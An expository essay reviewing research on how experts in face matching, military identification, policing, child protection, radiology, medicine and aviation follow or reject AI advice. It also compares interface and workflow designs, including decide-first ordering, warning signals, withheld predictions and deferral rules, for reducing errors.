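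In the published counts, participants switched to a correct answer from the system 1,513 times and to a wrong one 138 times, so they corrected about 11 mistakes for every right answer they gave up. But the system was also right 12 times as often as it was wrong. A rough calculation from the accuracy figures suggests that participants who disagreed with the system switched to its answer about half the time when it was right and about 40 per cent of the time when it was wrong, so they could barely tell good advice from bad. However, they could not look at the faces again before their final answer, whereas a border officer usually can.

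Hua and colleagues predicted that people would accept more of the system's errors when they had less time. They found no significant difference, but with only two errors in each time condition, they could easily have missed a real effect.

Volunteers in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* became more certain that two faces were the same when they saw the label "same", and more certain that they differed when they saw "different", but the labels didn't change how well they could tell matching pairs from non-matching ones. Labels from a human source influenced them as much as labels from a computer, much as Gaube and colleagues found with chest X-rays.

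People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, even without software. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which people missed about a quarter of the mismatched faces when 50% of pairs were mismatches, but nearly half of the mismatches when only 10% were. Other researchers have found the same effect in professionals. An unaided border officer will therefore miss many impostors because impostors are rare.

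Mueller's own participants were Londoners without special training. The system they used was right on all 160 pairs, and they knew it had been over 99.9 per cent accurate on similar ones. They could have scored 100 per cent by copying its answers, but none of them did.

### Cadets and the public

Research on military users is scarce. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The main comparison uses the AI's advice on the easier pictures, where all the features needed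 for a correct answer were at least partly visible.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Changed to the AI's wrong answer | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not change after correct advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

The percentages are shares of all trials in the table, including those with correct advice. When the advice was wrong, the public followed it in about 18 per cent of cases and the cadets in about 8 per cent, after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI.

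Kahn and colleagues call the last row algorithm aversion, and conclude that both groups rejected correct advice much more often than they accepted wrong advice. The row probably greatly overstates how often people rejected correct advice. The 702 people in the public sample each saw five easier pictures, about 45 per cent of them with AI advice, which makes about 1,580 trials. The table gives almost exactly this number, so it seems to include cases where the participant and the AI agreed from the start. Participants who had already given the right answer had no reason to change it, so keeping it doesn't show aversion to the AI.

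A proper rate of algorithm aversion counts only cases where the person's first answer was wrong and the advice was right. By that measure, Hua's participants rejected about half of the correct advice, and people in the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed rejected 66 per cent of it. Both groups accepted wrong advice less often than they rejected correct advice. When wrong advice contradicted a right answer, they accepted it in about 40 and 20 per cent of cases respectively. The conclusion about the cadets is therefore plausible, although the cadets' own figures can't establish it. Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the AI. Overall, the cadets changed their answers nearly as often after human advice (6.1 per cent) as after AI advice (6.5 per cent), which supports this explanation.

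Greater skill is one possible reason that cadets accepted wrong advice less often than the public. In five practice rounds without advice, cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly and the public 52 per cent, which is barely better than guessing. People who are guessing have little reason to defend their answers. The difference in how often the groups accepted wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five pictures are a crude measure of skill.

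The researchers favour another explanation, that cadets learn when to trust a system through military education and exposure to AI. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing (8.5 against 4.6 per cent). This was sensible given what they had been told, but the description was unrelated to whether the advice was correct, so the experiment couldn't show that paying attention to the description made cadets more accurate. The cadets and the public also differed in nationality and sex, and the public took part in 2022, before ChatGPT became widely known, while the cadets took part in 2025. Cadets are also trainees, and an experienced officer might resist wrong advice better, or might have used a reliable system for so long that she no longer checks it.

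The public sample came from a larger experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024), in which 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Japan, China and Russia, did the same task. People with the least AI background were slightly averse to algorithms. Automation bias was highest among those with a little more background, then levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

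The cadets knew more about AI than the public, so the curve could explain their advantage. However, AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice in the West Point comparison once the analysis accounted for each person's group. That analysis looked for a straight-line relationship and could have missed a curve. The upper end of the nine-country curve is also uncertain, because only 25 of the 9,000 participants correctly answered both questions about how AI works.

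### Aircraft shot down by mistake

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot. People often cite these deaths as examples of automation bias.

In 2004, Britain's Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry into the Tornado. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and fired in what they believed was self-defence. The army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their exercises had concentrated on generic threats instead of false alarms. The inquiry also blamed overly broad criteria for classifying missiles, weak rules of engagement, and missing communications equipment that would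 have given the crew a wider picture. The Tornado's identification signal, which should have marked it as friendly, had probably failed.

Trust in the machine explains part of this, since the crew acted on its classification. But they had little evidence against it, because the missing signal seemed to confirm the threat and they could not easily ask anyone else. It is therefore doubtful that they over-relied on the system in the strict sense. The greater error was made by those who told crews to trust a system that was not accurate enough. Kahn and colleagues likewise say that standing procedures, rather than an operator's bias, can cause such accidents.

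The rarity of enemy missiles also played a part. A task force of the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot batteries had engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile, even a very low misclassification rate puts friendly aircraft at risk. The task force found that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks, which coalition forces did not face in Iraq.

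Crews can also kill people by rejecting correct information. In 1988, the American warship *USS Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, with 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew overrode it under extreme stress. The Navy's investigation described a narrower contribution from the system, whose recorded data showed the aircraft climbing while crew members reported it descending towards them. The crew was fighting Iranian gunboats and expected an air attack, which seems to have led them to misread the display. There is little sign that they distrusted the computer, so "algorithm aversion" is a questionable name for what happened.

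There is less public evidence about newer systems. Kahn and colleagues report that US forces used the Maven Smart System extensively in the 2026 war against Iran, and that it gave commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. Officers who decide faster have less time to check a recommendation, but these reports do not cover how often anyone accepted a wrong one. According to early reports about Lavender, a system that Israel used in Gaza, operators approved its suggested targets within seconds. Kahn and colleagues think this is probably incorrect and attribute the system's use to the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, errors at that level resulted from a rule about acceptable risk, which training operators to be more sceptical would not have changed.

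### Arrests after a face match

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for a watch theft he had not committed. Face recognition software had linked a blurred image from a shop's security camera to an old driving licence photograph of him. Detectives then put his photograph in a line-up, and a security contractor who had seen the theft only on the recording picked him. In a 2024 settlement, the city agreed that its police would no longer make arrests based only on a face recognition result, or on a line-up that directly follows from one.

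In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams for indecent exposure. That August, *The New York Times* reported that facial recognition software had suggested him as one of several possible matches and that the victim had then picked him from a set of photographs. He was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described, and his phone's location data placed him miles away. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

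The witness's choice in these line-ups isn't independent of the software's match, because the software searches for the people who look most like the person in the image. If it returns an innocent man, he probably resembles the culprit more than anyone else in the line-up, so a witness is likely to choose him too. Detectives who treat the match and the witness's choice as two separate pieces of evidence are counting one resemblance twice, as Agarwal's radiologists double-counted faint shadows.

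Searches of large databases produce many false matches for the same reason that bag scanners do. If the software wrongly matches one face in a million, a search of ten million photographs returns about ten innocent people. The culprit may not be in the database, in which case every match is wrong.

The police became interested in these men because they relied on the software, but that doesn't explain why nobody compared a suspect's height with the victim's description or checked where he had been. A department can require these ordinary investigative steps whatever tool produced the name. *The Washington Post* found in January 2025 that 15 American police departments had arrested people after face recognition matches without independent evidence linking them to the crime. The paper counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the country. Such counts don't measure how often investigators are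 misled, because many errors never become public, and neither do the cases in which a detective discards a wrong match.

### Scores that staff overrode

A child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides a counterexample from real work. Its staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate, with the help of software that scores the risk to the child. For a time, a technical fault made the software miscalculate some of its inputs, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) used the fault as a natural experiment in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* and found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

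The staff could do this because they had other information. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, which summarises the study, explains that the fault affected data about families' earlier contacts with child welfare services, but staff could look up the correct history in the county's records. They also had the caller's account of what was happening to the child. A low score for a family with several serious earlier reports would have looked odd to anyone who had read the file.

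The staff may not have noticed that the scores were faulty. As with Rosbach's pathologists, a worker who forms her own view from the file will agree with correct scores more often than with wrong ones, even if she never suspects a fault. The study found that introducing the tool changed staff decisions, so they weren't simply ignoring it. But it can't show how many overrides came from recognising an error and how many from ordinary disagreement.

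For the child, why a worker overrode the score matters less than whether the worker had correct information and used it. The Patriot crew had a minute to decide and almost nothing to check the system against. The New York detectives arrested their suspect even though he didn't fit the description they had of the culprit. The hotline staff could override wrong scores because they had access to contrary evidence, consulted it and had the authority to act on it.

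## Changing when and how predictions are shown

The hotline staff could compare the score with a case file. Most experts can make a similar comparison, using a chart, an X-ray or a first impression, but how the software presents its prediction affects whether they do. Designers can show the prediction later, describe a situation instead of recommending an action, add a warning when the prediction is doubtful, or leave doubtful predictions out. Each of these changes can make experts follow wrong advice less often, but it can also make them follow correct advice less often, so a fair test has to measure both effects.

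### Deciding before the AI's answer appears

A decide-first workflow gives the expert her own judgement to compare with the AI's, so she notices when the two disagree. It is one of several *cognitive forcing functions*, steps that interrupt a quick judgement and make a person think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where checklists and pauses before a diagnosis serve this purpose. It also warns that too much interruption adds mental load and can lower performance.

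*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forcing designs on 199 online workers. For each photographed meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a lower-carbohydrate substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75 per cent of the meals. The first design was a decide-first workflow, the second showed the AI's suggestion only if participants clicked a button, and the third made them wait 30 seconds for it. For comparison, some participants saw the suggestion at once and others had no AI.

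| Right ingredient picked | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (calculated from the other rows) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Compared with having no AI, wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by 41 percentage points when they appeared immediately and by 22 points with the forcing designs. The designs therefore prevented almost half of the harm.

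When the AI was right, the forcing designs seem to have lowered accuracy by about 5 points, though this drop could be due to chance. If the drop is real, these designs raise average accuracy only when the AI is right less than about 79 per cent of the time. With an AI that is right 95 per cent of the time, they would lower it by almost 4 points.

The 27 per cent figure pools all three designs, and Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between them. The experiment is therefore evidence for making people think before they accept advice, but only indirect evidence for the decide-first workflow.

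Participants who liked and trusted the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. On average, participants were about as willing to use the forcing designs often (3.6 out of 5) as the simpler displays (3.8), though they found the forcing designs somewhat more complex. These ratings don't fit the experiment's reputation for showing that people dislike the designs that help them most.

Changing the order had less effect on radiologists. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet health company Mars to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's answers together with the image, and eight recorded their own answers before seeing the AI's. A red triangle marked each finding that the AI gave a confidence of at least 60 per cent. The table covers the findings on which radiologists usually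 agree, where the reference answers are most reliable.

| | AI shown at once | Decide first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Findings missed when AI was right | 11% | 8% |
| Findings missed when AI was wrong | 27% | 25% |

Deciding first improved accuracy by 4 points when the AI was wrong and reduced it by 2 when the AI was right. Only eight radiologists were in the decide-first group, so the gain could easily be due to chance. If both differences are real, showing the AI's answers immediately gives better average accuracy as long as the AI is right in more than two-thirds of cases, and across all findings it was right in 94 per cent.

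But radiologists who decided first missed fewer findings that were present, even when the AI was right. They were less accurate because they also reported more findings that were absent. A clinic might prefer this trade-off if it worries more about missed diagnoses than about needless follow-up tests.

Deciding first also took no extra time, with both groups averaging about 190 seconds per image. The order mattered little for life-threatening findings. When the AI flagged one, radiologists reported it 67 per cent of the time if they saw the flag at once and 65 per cent if they decided first. For less serious findings, the figures were 76 and 65 per cent. The radiologists may have examined the images more carefully when the animal's life was at stake.

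### When people defend their first answer

The main objection to the decide-first workflow is that people who have committed to an answer will defend it, even against good advice. The veterinary radiologists revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, and when the AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer about 5 per cent of the time.

Deciding first protected the radiologists from the AI's mistakes largely because they ignored the AI, and they should have followed it more often. The AI agreed with the reference answers on 94 per cent of findings and the decide-first radiologists on 90 per cent, and the two disagreed with each other on about 11 per cent. A finding is either present or absent, so one side must be right in each disagreement. To score 4 points higher, the AI must have been right in roughly two-thirds of them.

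The decide-first group's final answers were nearly the same as its unaided ones, so they can stand in for the unaided baseline that the study otherwise lacks. Compared with this baseline, wrong advice shown immediately lowered accuracy by about 4 points, and correct advice shown immediately raised it by about 2.

Fogliato and colleagues give several psychological reasons why people stick with a first answer. People look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and dislike abandoning something they have put effort into. Kirkebøen and colleagues found that people who reversed a decision felt more regret, even though the reversals improved the results. A radiologist who has just answered 33 questions may also not want to revisit them.

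Other experts revise their answers far more readily, as the endoscopists in Campagner's study did when wrong advice contradicted them. The same workflow can therefore leave experts stubborn in one setting and easily misled in another.

Physicians using a chatbot were also willing to revise their answers. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 American physicians written cases and a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. Twenty-seven physicians saw the AI's analysis before they answered. The other 43 first answered using ordinary resources such as Google and medical references, then pasted their answers into the chatbot. The AI also compared its diagnoses with the physician's and criticised each one.

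Physicians scored 85 per cent when the AI answered first and 82 per cent when it answered second, compared with 75 per cent for the second group's answers before they saw the AI's. The 3-point difference could be due to chance (95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). Physicians scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the score that matter most for treatment, when the AI answered first (95 per cent confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

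In the decide-first group, the score on these parts rose in 52 cases after the physician consulted the AI and fell in 12. The side-by-side comparison may have made it easier to reconsider a diagnosis, since it showed where the physician and the AI disagreed and why.

We can learn little from this trial about the effects of wrong advice, because the researchers did not deliberately add errors and the AI alone scored 87 per cent, well above the unaided physicians. When an AI is that much better, any order that makes physicians agree with it more will raise their scores. In Xu and colleagues' dermatology experiment, which included wrong predictions, answering before seeing the prediction seemed to help, but each condition had few physicians.

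Everett and colleagues also found that the chatbot anchored on the physicians' answers, even though it had been instructed to disregard them. When it received their answers first, its list of diagnoses included all three of theirs in 48 per cent of the cases the researchers checked, compared with 3 per cent when it answered first. A physician who sees the chatbot repeat her mistake may take this for independent confirmation. Software can avoid the problem by generating the AI's answer before it receives the physician's, and hiding it until she has committed to her own.

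### Describing a situation or recommending an action

Human factors researchers distinguish *status displays*, which describe what is happening, from *command displays*, which recommend what to do. For example, ice on an aircraft's wings and ice on its tail can both lead to a stall, but pilots recover from the two in nearly opposite ways. A status display might report ice on the tail, while a command display might recommend raising the flaps and pulling the nose up. With the status display, the pilot has to work out the response herself, so she may notice if the aircraft is not behaving as it would with ice on the tail.

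Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, compared the two in a flight simulator. The aid was a "smart icing system", a type of automation then under development. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) describe how such a system uses the whole aircraft as an ice sensor, by measuring how ice changes the aircraft's performance and control during flight.

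Nine pilots had a status display, nine had a command display and nine had no aid. Each flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. Sarter and Schroeder varied whether the aid was accurate, whether the pilot was familiar with the type of icing, when the ice appeared and whether the autopilot was on.

Accurate information from either display helped pilots handle the ice. Inaccurate information made them do worse than pilots with no aid, so this experiment measures harm directly. The harm was particularly large with the command display, and also when the type of icing was unfamiliar. A pilot who has never encountered a type of icing knows less that could help them question a wrong message.

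Sarter and Schroeder conclude that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. That standard is probably too strict. Suppose a command display leads to 2 more good outcomes than a status display per hundred approaches when the system is right, and 20 fewer per hundred when it is wrong. The command display would then be better on average if the system were right more than 91 per cent of the time. It could have an advantage when a pilot has only seconds to act. The experiment had nine pilots in each group, which is too few to settle how large the difference between the displays is.

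In Sivaraman and colleagues' experiment on sepsis, by contrast, physicians made better decisions with a plain recommendation than with less prescriptive advice, even though most of the recommendations were poor. The physicians probably had more time to reconsider a recommendation that looked wrong than a pilot has near the runway.

Ohio State's experiment with nurses also shows the limits of a status display. The red bar showed a patient's risk without recommending any action, yet it misled the nurses badly. A nurse's hardest task is judging whether the patient is deteriorating, and once she has done that, the response is often obvious. A display that supplies this judgement leaves her little to work out, whatever its form.

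The format of a chatbot's explanation can also matter. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* found that 101 American radiologists benefited most from step-by-step reasoning, and that a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice.

### Signals of doubt

Experts often know only how accurate a system is on average, so they can't tell which cases to check. Suppose a system is right 80 per cent of the time and could put a warning on a quarter of its predictions. Half of the predictions with a warning are right, as are 90 per cent of the rest. An expert who followed every prediction would be right in 80 per cent of cases. If she judged the cases with a warning herself, with 70 per cent accuracy, and followed the other predictions, she would be right in 85 per cent.

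McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting trust calibration*, applied this idea to the icing problem by giving pilots continually updated information about the system's confidence in its own performance. The pilots' trust then matched the system's reliability more closely than when they knew only how well it performed overall.

A system's confidence can be misplaced, so Qazi and colleagues had several language models assess the advice instead. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June 2026, follows up their earlier trial. In the new study, 72 physicians trained in using AI evaluated six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

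Half of the design was a statement of how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests. The other half, specific to each case, was a numerical rating of the recommendation and a traffic light. Three language models from different families rated the recommendation, and the mean of their ratings set the light's colour. A control group saw only the recommendations.

According to the trial's registration, the light is red if the mean rating is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100 per cent, and green only at 100 per cent. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 85 per cent, ratings of 90, 85 and 70 produce a red light because their mean is about 82, while ratings of 95, 92 and 90 produce an orange one because their mean is about 92. Even a green light appears with a standard warning about relying on AI.

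Physicians who received the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the earlier trial, planted errors in half of the cases had lowered scores by 14 points. If the two trials are comparable, the signals recovered roughly half of the loss. But the trials used different physicians and different versions of ChatGPT, and the confidence interval is so wide that the true benefit could be very small.

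The traffic light depends on the models not sharing the same mistake. If each model misses a given error 20 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all three miss it in fewer than one case in a hundred. But language models learn from much of the same text, and may all have picked up the same outdated treatment advice. They would then rate that advice highly, and the physician would see no red light. The registration lists GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the three raters, so GPT-5.1 was to judge advice that came from ChatGPT-5.1.

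Planted errors may also be unusually easy for models to catch. The researchers added them, so they might not be mistakes that ChatGPT would make. A model that can produce the right diagnosis will flag a wrong one put in its place. When ChatGPT gets a case wrong by itself, the other models are more likely to have trouble with it too. The traffic light therefore probably worked better in the trial than it would on ChatGPT's own mistakes.

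Physicians received the accuracy statement and the traffic light together, so the trial can't show which of them helped. The statement encourages general suspicion, which helps when half of the cases contain errors, as they did here, but not when errors are rare. The traffic light is more useful if it can direct physicians' suspicion to the cases with errors. To separate the two effects, researchers would need groups that receive only one of the signals. They would also need a group without ChatGPT to find out whether the signals only reduced the harm or made physicians perform better than they would alone.

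Such signals can give false warnings. A physician may discard a correct recommendation because it has a red light, and if false warnings are frequent, she may stop paying attention to red lights, as screeners do with alarms. The preprint's abstract gives a single difference in scores for sound and flawed recommendations combined.

A plain statement of confidence may help much less than a traffic light, because an expert can know that a prediction is uncertain without knowing what to do about it. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, one group saw the message "The AI is X % confident in its suggestion" whenever the AI was unsure. When the suggestion was wrong, this group did no better than people who saw only an explanation. In Agarwal's study, radiologists saw the AI's exact probabilities, and uncertain predictions made their readings worse.

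### Showing no prediction

If uncertain predictions do more harm than good, a system could leave them out. Designers can set a range of scores, such as 20 to 60 per cent, within which the screen shows no prediction. They also need a second check for cases unlike the training data, because a model can still give these very high or low scores. For example, a system trained on adults' chest X-rays may do this with a child's X-ray, so the software would have to measure how much the new image differs from those it was trained on.

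The break-even formula shows when withholding advice improves experts' accuracy. With the figures from the earlier example (experts are 80 per cent accurate alone, 90 per cent with correct advice and 45 per cent with wrong advice), the threshold is about 78 per cent. Suppose that the system is right in 95 per cent of 800 confident cases and 60 per cent of 200 uncertain ones. Its overall accuracy of 88 per cent is above the threshold, but its accuracy on the uncertain cases is below it.

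| Expert accuracy | Confident cases | Uncertain cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| All predictions shown | 87.75% | 72% | 84.6% |
| Uncertain ones withheld, expert unaffected by the blank | 87.75% | 80% | 86.2% |
| Uncertain ones withheld, expert reassured by the blank | 87.75% | 65% | 83.2% |

The last row assumes that experts take a missing prediction as a sign that nothing is wrong, and that their accuracy on those cases falls to 65 per cent. Withholding predictions then does more harm than showing them all. It helps only if experts are right in more than 72 per cent of the cases where no prediction is shown.

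Research on missing flags suggests this is a serious risk. In Alberdi and colleagues' experiment, film readers using the computer recalled fewer than half as many of the cancers it left unmarked as readers without it. However, a missing mark in that experiment meant the software had detected nothing suspicious, whereas a withheld prediction means the software's result is too uncertain to show. An expert who understood this difference might look harder when a prediction is withheld, but the two can look identical on the screen.

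A missing flag seems to have influenced the veterinary radiologists. Those who saw the AI's answers from the start reported 48 per cent of the findings just above the 60 per cent threshold, which had a red triangle, and 20 per cent of those just below it, which had none. Part of this gap reflects the X-rays themselves, because the group that decided first reported 40 and 25 per cent of the same findings. The comparison suggests that a triangle raised the share reported by about 8 percentage points and that its absence lowered it by about 5.

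Neither figure is precise, but the gap at the threshold was significantly larger for radiologists who saw the triangles immediately. The radiologists seem to have treated a missing triangle partly as a "no", even though the AI's confidence barely differed between the two sides of the threshold and they could see the exact percentage for every finding. In the decide-first group, radiologists withdrew a finding 18 times after seeing that the AI had not flagged it.

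None of these experiments tested deliberately withholding predictions, so they can only suggest how experts would respond to it. With a message such as "No prediction: this patient differs from those in the training data", a nurse would at least know that a missing prediction does not mean the patient is fine. Researchers would still have to test whether she then examines the patient more carefully, and whether she keeps doing so after seeing many such messages.

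Withholding uncertain predictions also raises the share of visible predictions that are right, in the example from 88 to 95 per cent. Experts might therefore check them less. The system was confident about the mistakes that remain, so they would come with no warning. Some designs go further and change who decides, sending uncertain cases to people and leaving the rest to the AI alone.

### The choices compared

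The last column of the table covers evidence from trained professionals. Results from lay people count in that column only as a reason to run a test with experts.

| Choice | Error it can reduce | Error it can cause | Evidence with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert decides before the AI's answer appears | Giving up a judgement she would have made correctly alone | Defending a wrong first answer against correct advice | Moderate that order changes how far experts agree with the AI, weak that deciding first improves decisions: 19 veterinary radiologists, and 70 physicians in a trial without planted errors |
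| Advice appears after a delay or on request | Accepting wrong advice without thinking | Losing time, or never opening correct advice | Very weak: Buçinca and colleagues tested lay people |
| Status display instead of command display | Carrying out a wrong recommendation | Responding more slowly or less well to correct information | Mixed: better for 27 pilots when information was wrong, but less prescriptive advice did worse with 228 physicians |
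| Warning signal for each case | Following wrong advice that the signal detects | Rejecting correct advice after a false warning, or trusting an error that has no warning | Promising but early: one preprint with 72 physicians, which tested two signals together, and one simulator study with pilots |
| No prediction when the system is unsure | Following weak or misleading predictions | Reading the blank as an all-clear, or losing correct advice | Indirect: missing marks and flags lowered detection among film readers and probably among veterinary radiologists |

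## Dividing the work, training people and assigning responsibility

A hospital can limit which AI predictions its experts see. It can let the AI decide some cases alone, give others to an expert who never sees the AI's output, and have two readers judge the rest independently. A wrong prediction can't mislead an expert who doesn't see it. But nobody checks the cases the AI decides alone, so the hospital has to choose those cases well.

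### How a deferral rule chooses

A deferral rule determines whether to accept the AI's answer in each case or pass the case to a person. An early example is CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow). Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) tested it on breast cancer and tuberculosis screening in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*. *Nature Medicine* published the work in July 2023.

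To set up the rule, a hospital needs three things from each past case: the AI's score, from 0 (certainly no disease) to 1 (certainly disease); the clinician's reading; and whether the patient had the disease, as shown by a biopsy, for example (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023, *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*). The rule uses no images and does not change the AI.

For each score, CoDoC then compares the clinicians with the AI. Let p₁ and p₀ be how common the score is among patients with and without the disease. Let c₁ and c₀ be the shares of those patients whom clinicians classify correctly, and a₁ and a₀ the same shares for the AI. The clinicians' advantage at that score is

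λp₁(c₁ − a₁) + (1 − λ)p₀(c₀ − a₀).

If the result is above zero, the case goes to a clinician. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much finding disease counts compared with clearing healthy people.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 past patients had cancer. Of these 10,000, 200 had scores in a band just high enough for the AI to recall them all, and 10 of the 200 had cancer. Clinicians recalled 8 of the 10 with cancer and 19 of the 190 without. If clinicians decide in this band, they miss 2 cancers that the AI would have caught, but spare 171 women a needless recall. With λ at 0.5, one missed cancer counts as much as 99 needless recalls, so the 2 missed cancers outweigh the 171 recalls and the AI decides. With λ at 0.4, one missed cancer counts as much as 66 needless recalls, so the clinicians decide. Someone has to choose λ, because it expresses how bad each kind of error is, which can't be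 worked out from the data.

The set used to train CoDoC's rule for British mammograms had 12,169 cases but only 243 cancers, so a narrow band of scores may contain one cancer or none. CoDoC therefore smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores. Without smoothing, many different cutoffs fit the past cases equally well, and there is no way to tell which will work on new patients. Under the resulting rule, the AI usually decides cases with very low or very high scores, and clinicians read the rest without AI.

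Dvijotham and colleagues tested the rule on the records of 25,856 British women. In Britain two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third opinion may settle disagreements. This double reading found 67.6 per cent of the cancers that were diagnosed within 39 months and cleared 96.1 per cent of the healthy women. When CoDoC passed only its doubtful cases to double reading, the figures rose to 68.3 and 96.9 per cent, and radiologists did about two-thirds less reading. The preprint's abstract reports 25 per cent fewer false alarms, but these percentages imply about 20 per cent fewer.

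The rule did not help with every AI system. For two of five commercial tuberculosis systems, no rule based on the AI's score could have achieved a significant improvement. A deferral rule needs a score that shows where the AI is weaker than the clinician, and not every system produces one.

These results all come from historical readings by radiologists who were working through a full caseload. If an AI removes most of the healthy women's cases, a higher share of the remaining cases will be cancers. People miss rare targets more often than common ones, as the face-matching experiments found, so radiologists may find more of the remaining cancers, but they may also recall too many women.

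### Screening programmes that divide the work

Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. As *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains, the AI sent low- and intermediate-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two. It also gave the radiologists decision support, so they did not read independently of it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44 per cent less reading.

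Finding more cancers is useful only if some of the extra ones would have done harm. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a mammogram that seemed clear. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20 per cent or more, and it narrowly did. Screening caught 80.5 per cent of cancers with AI and 73.8 per cent without, and specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups.

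This is the best evidence that dividing the work can succeed, because the trial assigned women to groups at random and followed them long enough to count missed cancers. The trial tested triage and decision support together, so the separate effect of having only one reader for low-risk mammograms is unknown. It also did not measure deaths.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes a different division of work in the German PRAIM study. Vara, which makes the software, took part in the research. The AI tagged the least suspicious mammograms "normal" in the radiologist's worklist and gave no prediction when its confidence was low. For the most suspicious mammograms, it showed nothing unless the radiologist judged them unsuspicious. An alert then marked the suspicious area and prompted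 her to reconsider.

Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts, accepted 1,077, and diagnosed 204 cancers among the mammograms they reconsidered. After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and radiologists recalled about the same share of women in both groups. Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. Many probably would have been, but the second radiologist in double reading might have caught some.

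The study covered 461,818 women but did not assign them at random. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each mammogram, and some used it for those tagged "normal" and read the rest in their old software. The researchers weighted the data to correct for this. Their result held up in several checks, but it is weaker evidence than MASAI's.

Neither programme kept the AI and the radiologists fully apart. In Sweden's ScreenTrustCAD study, the radiologists could not see the AI's results. The AI acted as a third reader, and any mammogram it scored highly went to a consensus conference, even if neither radiologist had found it suspicious. This arrangement did better than ordinary double reading.

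Independence matters because a radiologist can catch cancers that the AI misses. Suppose that the AI misses 20 per cent of cancers, a radiologist working alone misses 25 per cent, and their errors are unrelated. Together they miss 5 per cent. If she sees the AI's clean result first and therefore dismisses a quarter of the cancers she would have flagged, they miss nearly 9 per cent.

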